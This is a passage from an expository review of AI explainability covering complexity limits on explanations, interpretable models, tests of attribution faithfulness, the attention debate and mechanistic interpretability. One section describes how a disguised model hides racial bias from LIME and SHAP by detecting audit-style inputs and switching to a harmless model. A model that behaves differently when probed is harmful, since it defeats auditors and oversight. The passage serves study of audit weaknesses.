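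*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes understanding a subject as a whole, which is compatible with some falsehood, from understanding why something happened. It argues that post hoc explanations can provide a weak understanding of a model as a whole, but not an understanding of why something happened.

It seems reasonable to require that the falsehood in a harmless idealisation not change the answer to the question at hand, and that someone know when it would. The lender's surrogate meets the first condition if Ben asks whether savings would get him the loan, because it gives him 80 points instead of 70 and either score is enough. It fails that condition if the lender also sets interest rates by score, because it gives 80 points both to Ann and to the applicant with a high income and savings, whose true scores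 are 90 and 70. A surrogate that cites race fails when someone asks which inputs the model used, however well it predicts the scores.

The comparison with physics is weakest on the second condition. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. Sheh and Monteath point out that, in general, the only way to find out where a surrogate for a network goes wrong, and by how much, is to try inputs. The lender can do this because it can run both models on any applicant, but Ben has to rely on the lender or an auditor having done it.

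### Proofs about simplicity and error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned Rudin's third step into a theorem. Rao measures a model's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. An explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity could not be higher than the explanation's.

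The result that a simpler explanation must fail on at least one input follows almost directly from the definition, and it proves less than it may seem to. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest possible program, not by the size of the network. Suppose a network with ten thousand weights makes the same eight decisions as the lender's formula. As a rule for turning applicants into decisions, it is no more complex than "approve anyone with at least two of the three". No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the size of a network is not enough to tell whether a short exact description of it exists. The guaranteed failure could also affect only one applicant in a billion.

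Rao also estimates how long an explanation has to be when a model's output changes gradually with its inputs. One can divide the range of each input into slices and record one output for each resulting box. Ten slices per input make 1,000 boxes for three inputs and 10³⁰ for thirty. This shows that an explanation of that length is enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one. Rao also gives a minimum error for explanations of a given length, but it can't hold for all such models, because a model that gives everyone the same score can be explained exactly in one line.

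The full description of a random yes-or-no function is a table with one bit for each possible input. Rao claims that any explanation noticeably shorter than this table will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof, which counts the possible explanations of each length, supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. For example, an explanation that copies 60% of the table and answers "yes" for the rest would be wrong about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. The corrected result still shows that a function with no pattern has no good short explanation, but it has little bearing on trained models, which predict well only because there are patterns to find.

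Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible explanation error all at once. The theorem about complexity rules out zero error for a model whose complexity exceeds what people can take in. To rule out negligible error as well, Rao says that the minimum error becomes substantial as models grow more complex, but doesn't prove this. The minimum in the proof is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which doesn't grow with the model's complexity. A regulator could therefore still ask for a readable explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a million, although not every model is guaranteed to have one.

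### Performance and the difficulty of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a different kind of limit, which connects the length of an explanation with how well the model performs and how hard its task is. They have in mind models that produce text or images, often with some randomness. Their inequality is

E[−log *Q*(*y*|*x*)] + E[*L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*y*|*x*)] + *c*,

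where E means the average over inputs *x* and the outputs *y* that really go with them. If we measure everything in bits, the terms are:

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the real output. The first term is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and a lower value means better performance. A model that gives the real output a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits.
- *e* is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on input *x*. This means that a fixed program can calculate from it, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every possible output. |*e*| is its length in characters and *L* is the largest number of bits per character.
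- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Its average measures how complex the task is.
- *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The argument uses data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use a standard code that gives likely outputs short labels. The label for *y* takes about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the label together are enough to reproduce *y*, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The small logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

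Suppose the right answers to some set of prompts have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and a model's log perplexity on them is 3,000 bits. Ignoring small terms, a completely faithful explanation must average at least 7,000 bits per prompt, or 1,000 characters at 7 bits each. Ordinary prose would have to be several times longer, because its letters are partly predictable and so carry less information. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They use shortness as a proxy for interpretability, arguing that nobody can follow an extremely long explanation. A long but repetitive explanation doesn't contradict their conclusion, since a short program could replace it.

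A complex task doesn't always require a long explanation. A record of 1,000 coin tosses typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and the inequality allows the very short explanation "heads and tails are equally likely". The limit matters only if the outputs have a complicated structure that the model has learned, so that its log perplexity is well below their complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to compute. They hypothesize that language is complex in the required sense, and support this by pointing out that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

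The inequality also doesn't prevent us from explaining the lender's decisions. A program needs only a few bits to print "approve" or "refuse", so the right-hand side is tiny. Even "Ben: refuse, with certainty" could be a completely faithful explanation in this sense, because it predicts the output perfectly, although it gives no reason for the refusal.

The theorem doesn't apply to partial explanations, because they aren't meant to determine every probability. For example, "The chatbot would have answered differently without the word 'not' in the prompt" can be true and short whatever the task. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and using a surrogate in place of the model where some loss of performance is acceptable. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about feature attributions applies to small models too, but only to particular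 methods.

### Models that people can read

The lender could avoid the problem by replacing its formula with −10 + 50*I* + 40*R* + 40*S*. Although this formula describes the old scores incorrectly, it would describe the new ones exactly and leave all eight decisions unchanged. Rudin's fifth step recommends this kind of replacement, which is possible only if a readable model performs well enough. Researchers have developed several types of readable model.

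An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. A contribution doesn't have to be proportional to its input. Risk could rise slowly with age until 65 and then quickly, and a person could see this on a graph. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, as the lender's original formula does with 40*IR. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to the pneumonia data in which asthma appeared to protect patients. The model had a separate term for asthma, so doctors could see the mistake and remove or correct it. A network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Even with the additive model, someone who didn't know how hospitals treat asthma might have accepted the asthma term.

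Rule lists and sparse decision trees use a small number of conditions. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If the penalty for each rule, λ, is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS searches an enormous number of possible lists by skipping most of them, which provably can't be the best. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of error on each of 130 items, about 73% of forms will contain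 at least one mistake. A short list has fewer entries to get wrong, and a defendant can see that it uses sex and age and object.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that a simple public model can match a secret one, but not that it can match a complicated one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Images need a different approach because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with typical examples and adds up the weighted similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not a post hoc explanation. But the layers that measure similarity are still an ordinary network, and a person may not be able to tell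 whether two throats match in colour, texture or something else. *SIDE* (2025) shortens the explanations of such networks while keeping high performance on ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs. Its training procedure is complicated, and the paper warns that a model can still generate misleading explanations.

A concept-bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour, and then uses only those to predict the label. A lender's version might take bank statements as input, predict whether the applicant has a clean record, and put the answer into the formula. Ben could then correct a wrong answer and see the new score, but he couldn't see how the network had got that answer from his statements. People also have to label the concepts in the training data, and omitting an important concept can make the predictions worse.

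### Do readable models predict as well?

Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the inputs are already meaningful, such as income and repayment record. Many people assume instead that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. DARPA's call for proposals had a chart of this trade-off, but Rudin points out that it was not based on any data.

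One piece of evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize from FICO, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed no worse than the explained black boxes. More evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% when the data was held fixed. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls that engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in the data, after which these models became more accurate than the black boxes had been. This suggests an advantage of interpretable models, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the data improved along the way.

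All this evidence comes from Rudin, who designs interpretable models, and most of it concerns tabular data with meaningful features. The stroke list that Páez cites, which Rudin also worked on, gave a similar result. It performed about as well as one standard method and not much worse than two others. None of this shows how often an organisation would lose accuracy by switching to an interpretable model.

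Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Variety matters because a thousand slightly different versions of one network would also make a large set. Noise in the data makes the set larger. If a model is right about 80% of 1,000 test loans, chance can easily shift that figure by a percentage point or more, so the test can't reliably separate it from a simpler model that scores 79%. Rudin told Scallan that several proofs now show that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Data on loans, crime and much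 of healthcare are noisy. The argument gives less reason to expect a good simple model for tasks with little noise, such as recognising clear photographs.

The equally accurate models in a Rashomon set can rely on different inputs, so an input's importance in one model doesn't show that it is important for predicting default. These models can also disagree about individual applicants. If one model refuses an applicant whom another would have approved, even a perfect explanation of the first model doesn't justify the lender's choice to use it instead of the second.

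Interpretable models are often harder to build, because restricting a model's form makes a good one harder to find and someone has to decide what counts as readable in each field. Companies may also earn less from a model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would provide some of the missing evidence on how the two compare.

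In 2018 Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. By 2026 Rudin had co-authored the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which acknowledges that nobody knows how to make language models interpretable by design. Post hoc methods, it adds, are often the only tools available for language models. Rudin's fifth step therefore offers no replacement for a chatbot at present, and researchers have to work with partial accounts of what the network does.

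## Tests of whether attributions follow the model

Anyone can check Ann's attributions by hand because the lender's formula is short, but a network with millions of weights is too large to check this way. Researchers also have no known answer to compare the network's attributions with, since they wouldn't need attributions if they already knew what mattered to it. Between 2018 and 2022 they developed indirect tests, in which they alter the network, the input or the training data and predict what effect this would have on a correct attribution. The tests need no human subjects, and most are still in use.

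### Randomising the network

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and redrawing the map. They randomised Inception v3, a network that labels photographs, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations of a late layer. But guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for a photograph of a bird even when every weight was random.

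With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages, but when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the attributions, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. An edge detector, an image filter that uses no network, produces similar pictures. People who judge maps by eye can therefore mistake an object's outline for evidence about the network.

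Whether a method passes also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passes this version of the test. In a photograph of a single bird, a good map and an edge map both trace the bird, so a method could explain the trained network correctly and still give a similar map for the random one.

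### Deleting the important inputs

Another test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall only because the altered images are unlike any the network saw in training. This concern led Sundararajan and colleagues to turn to axioms. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information remained in the altered photographs.

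"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed deleting the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then training new networks and measuring their accuracy. The better the attribution, the more accuracy should fall. The paper first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy soon dropped without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 uninformative inputs had been deleted.

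| How Hooker and colleagues chose the 90% of pixels to delete | Accuracy on ImageNet after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice, and they also did worse at this level of deletion with photographs of birds and of food. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better.

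However, a method can score poorly even when its attributions are correct. If it correctly marks the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a grey outline from which a new network can still recognise the bird. Retraining also replaces the model that the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose the lender's files also record whether an applicant has a savings card, held by everyone with savings and nobody else. The formula ignores the card. If the lender deleted savings and fitted a new model, that model would use the card and predict just as well, so savings would seem unimportant even though the original formula gives 40 points for them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs.

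Good scores can also be misleading. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that scored slightly below GradCAM on the retraining test. Smoothing the method's maps raised its score to about GradCAM's level, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this test and in a later variant. This bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects and so left fewer redundant pixels.

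### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model that relies on signals they already know. In 2022 Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim trained image networks to rely on artificial signals, such as a blurred background, and checked whether explanation methods revealed them. The methods were ineffective when the person using them didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network didn't use.

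Tests with known answers have found failures on other kinds of data too. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which attribution methods missed relevant inputs and gave others the wrong weight.

Planted shortcuts are usually simpler than real ones. One hospital's scans might differ from another's in contrast, cropping and patient age all at once, and a method that finds a bright tag in the corner may not find such a mixture. Planting a signal also doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, so the experimenter has to remove the signal and confirm that the predictions change.

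### A biased model with innocent explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from both methods. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, and these copies often look unlike real cases. The paper combined a biased model, a harmless model and a detector that guesses whether a case is real. The combined system uses the biased model for real cases and switches to the harmless one whenever the detector recognises an altered copy.

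In the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, the biased model labelled every African-American defendant high risk and nobody else. In one example, LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other input zero. Once the model was disguised, LIME gave race zero and gave 0.42 to a made-up input unrelated to race. It ranked the made-up input first for every defendant held out for testing. The disguise against SHAP moved race out of first place for 84% of these defendants, or 67% when the harmless model used two made-up inputs. The model disguised against LIME made the same decision as the biased model for every held-out defendant, and the one disguised against SHAP did so for 91%.

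This shows that when a developer has a reason to cheat, an innocent-looking explanation doesn't prove that the model is unbiased. It is weak evidence of how often LIME or SHAP misdescribes an ordinary model, because training is unlikely to produce a detector for altered copies by accident. An auditor could also have caught this particular bias without any explanation, by comparing the decisions for black and white defendants. Work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

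### When methods disagree

With no known correct attribution to check against, practitioners often run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one said the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

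Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP ranked image patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies, had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know which explanation to choose.

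Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient for Ben is 60 for his record, 40 for savings and 30 for income, whereas his Shapley values from the zero baseline are nonzero only for income. Both are right, because the gradient measures what would raise his score and the Shapley values show where his 30 points came from. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on the COMPAS data. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

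The measure can also exaggerate disagreement. If two methods rank the same 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the other's first word last, no word has the same position in both lists and the score is zero. To use any of these results, a practitioner needs to know which question each method answers.

### What the attention dispute was about

Many language models calculate attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation counts in the next step. The weights add up to 1, and people often display them as a heat map to show which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should match other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

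In the recurrent networks Jain and Wallace tested, which read text word by word in both directions, attention did not generally agree with gradients, and changing the attention did not generally change the output. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that didn't mix information between words. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "was" and got practically the same output. They concluded that neither heat map could be said to show the word responsible. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and shifting attention away from them changed the output.

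Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test assumes a prediction can have only one explanation. The lender's applicant had three reasons for approval, each sufficient on its own, and a test that rejected a reason whenever another would suffice would reject all three. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that several plausible explanations might exist.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time, without finding a model that would produce the changed weights. They trained complete networks that made the same predictions with different attention, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's. They then used each network's attention weights to guide a simple model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 (on a scale where 1 is perfect)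 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. So the original weights contained information about which words were useful.

That result doesn't establish that the network used those words as the heat map suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative networks are a problem for anyone seeking one faithful account, but not for someone who only wants a plausible rationale, whose plausibility has to be tested with people. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work arguing that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the language task. The original figures don't carry over directly to today's chatbots, which combine many sets of attention weights in every layer. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that other researchers have asked why anyone should look to attention for faithful explanations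 when attribution methods already exist.

### Agreement as evidence

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose using agreement between methods as evidence, as scientists do when different instruments give the same reading. The methods must have the same goal, so the conflict over Ben's inputs wouldn't count against either method. The methods should give the same explanation for the same model or case, and different explanations for different ones.

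Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that a model uses race or doesn't, and two methods each give the right answer 80% of the time. If both report that the model uses race, the probability that it does is 94% if their errors are independent, but only 80%, the same as with one method, if they always make the same mistakes.

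Attribution methods share sources of error. The photograph itself stays visible in the attributions from both gradient times input and integrated gradients, so the two can agree on a bird's outline whatever the network has learned. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of the input, and Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME to varying degrees. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control how much attribution methods disagree when training a model, so they can also encourage agreement.

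Schuster and Boge recognise that methods can agree and all be wrong, so they first require each method on its own to give similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones. Guided backpropagation would fail this check on Adebayo and colleagues' photographs. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, as they must, because different cases, such as Ben and the applicant with nothing, can share a sufficient reason. But an auditor who has only a disguised model could see stable, matching explanations for every defendant and still miss the bias. Schuster and Boge offer no experiments, and say that researchers still need to use cases with known answers to find out how well the criteria predict correct explanations.

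### What passing a test shows

Failing a test can rule a method out for a particular job. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, it can't help an engineer find a fault in them. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can pass the randomisation test and still point to the wrong pixels. This would happen if a method calculated the gradient and then moved its values to different pixels in a fixed, scrambled order, since its map would still change with the weights. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies this test to a new image model, takes the change in the model's maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

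A deletion test or a test with a planted answer would probably expose the scrambled method, which is a reason to use several tests. Stefanowski also recommends using several, but finds that there are still too few comparative studies and too few datasets with known explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field lacks any clear empirical signal of progress, unlike deep learning, where researchers could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks.

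These tests measure average performance, so a method that did well on all of them could still be wrong about the one scan in front of a doctor. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet figures, for example, cover 50,000 test photographs. For a single decision, it is often better to follow Bilodeau and colleagues' advice and query the model directly, by altering the case and seeing how the output changes, provided that the altered case is realistic.

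## Experiments on the mechanisms inside networks

Researchers can find out what a network responds to by altering its input, but to learn how it gets from the input to the output, they have to examine and alter the activations in between. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is easier than biology in one way, because researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. The main difficulty is knowing which parts of the network to look for, since nobody designed them.

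### Concepts as directions

A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept a person has chosen. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra". They run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped pictures. For each zebra photograph *x*, they then calculate

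∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* turns them into the zebra score. This is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the "stripes" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

With so many dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two small sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from those of "concepts" made of random pictures. But if most of the striped pictures also show grass, the direction may partly represent grass. A concept's score also measures only how often stripes raise the network's zebra score, not by how much. Unlike a concept-bottleneck network, which must decide using its chosen concepts, an ordinary network may rely on something nobody thought to test.

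### Features and superposition

Researchers first looked at single units to find concepts that nobody had chosen in advance. Many units seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves several units. Researchers call these concepts, or the directions that represent them, features.

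Two units can hold three features in this way. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced around a circle. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. But all three features affect the first unit, so no single concept is a sensible label for it.

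A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features from the activations. It turns the activations *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative, and then rebuilds *x* by adding up the feature directions in proportion to those strengths. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The left-hand term penalises a bad copy, and the other term penalises using many features at once. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. In the two-unit example, the second feature alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions followed the units would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, whereas one with a direction along the feature would need a single strength of 1, so the penalty favours the feature.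 The penalty also distorts the copy slightly, because it lowers the best strength from 1 to 1 − λ/2.

The researcher chooses λ and the number of features, and both affect the result. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones.

People usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, but the label may not describe what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe two features that both responded to the word "green" and raised the probability of green-related words. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. That second feature mattered when the question was about green's hex code, the number that represents the colour in web pages.

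They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out, from ten groups of similar-looking features, the one that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it was shown only the passages and 0.355 when it was also shown which words and later features each candidate affected. Even with all this information, a description was a weak guide to what a feature would do.

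### Altering an activation

The most direct way to find out what part of a network does is to change its activation and see how the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and replace an activation in the second run with the corresponding one from the first. If this moves the second run's output towards the first's, the inserted activation carried information that the rest of the network used.

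Researchers repeat this for many parts to look for a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. In a well-known example from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detected that "John" occurred twice, some steered the model away from the repeated name, and some copied the remaining one. When the researchers switched off the heads that did the copying, other heads partly took over. A part can therefore contribute to a behaviour even if switching it off barely changes the output.

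### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

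They first built a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features to imitate the network's layers of neurons. These neurons do most of the processing within each word. For each prompt, they added error terms to cover the gap between the imitation and the original, and took the original's attention patterns as given. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows.

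The full graph is very large, so they removed the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand. The simplified graph had an arrow from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and a group for "say a capital" led to "say Austin". Another arrow went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contained a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they pushed the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features instead weakened the "say a capital" features and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland,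 the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only memorised that Austin goes with Dallas, replacing Texas with California would probably not have produced California's capital. The swap doesn't rule out that this memorised shortcut also contributes to the normal answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. They found features for a planned rhyme before the line began in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied.

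Some checks on the graphs are also weaker than they look, because the intervention technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also warn that an auditor who found nothing dangerous with these methods would have only modest evidence of safety, because the methods could easily have missed the important part.

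### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

The Dallas experiment tested a rough two-step explanation. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, makes this kind of test exact. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its intermediate variables with a part of the network. They run the algorithm and the network on one input and save the matched states, then run both on another input with the saved states swapped in. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs match after every such swap.

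The lender's model shows how the test works. Suppose one part of the network calculates the points for income and record together, *P* = 30*I* + 20*R* + 40*IR*, and another adds 40 points for savings. The proposed algorithm, the counting rule, calculates *K* = *I* + *R* and approves if *K* + *S* is at least 2. The test takes the applicant who has only savings and replaces *P* and *K* with their values from Ben's application, 30 and 1. The network then gets 30 + 40 = 70 and the algorithm gets 1 + 1 = 2, so both approve. They agree for every other pair of applicants too, so the counting rule passes.

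Swapping states can rule out an algorithm even if it makes the same decisions as the network in all eight cases. Suppose another algorithm counts record and savings before adding income. We match its count with the network's points for record and savings, then replace Ann's values in both with those of an applicant who has nothing. The algorithm has only her income left and refuses, while the network still has 30 points for income and the 40-point bonus, which is enough to approve. If we include the bonus in the swap and use the state from the applicant who has only a clean record, the network gives Ann 50 points and refuses, but the algorithm approves.

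An intervention can't distinguish counting from adding points if the only output is the decision. Counting is then a correct but coarse account of how the model decides. If the output is the score, counting fails, because Ben and the applicant with only a clean record both have a *K* of 1, but Ben earns 30 points and the other applicant earns 20. An intervention shows that changing a particular state has a certain effect in the cases tested. The right level of description also depends on what someone wants explained.

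The test must also restrict how the algorithm can be matched to the network. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network under mild assumptions. They obtained perfect scores even on language models with random weights. Researchers usually require each variable in the algorithm to match a simple set of directions in the activations. That is reasonable if networks store information this way, but passing a swap test doesn't show that they do.

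### Matching steps, and choosing among explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match a model's steps as well as its outputs. They call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely the intermediate states an explanation gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer, over a given range of inputs.

They also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself and not, for example, the rule for picking the next word from the network's probabilities. It must also refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

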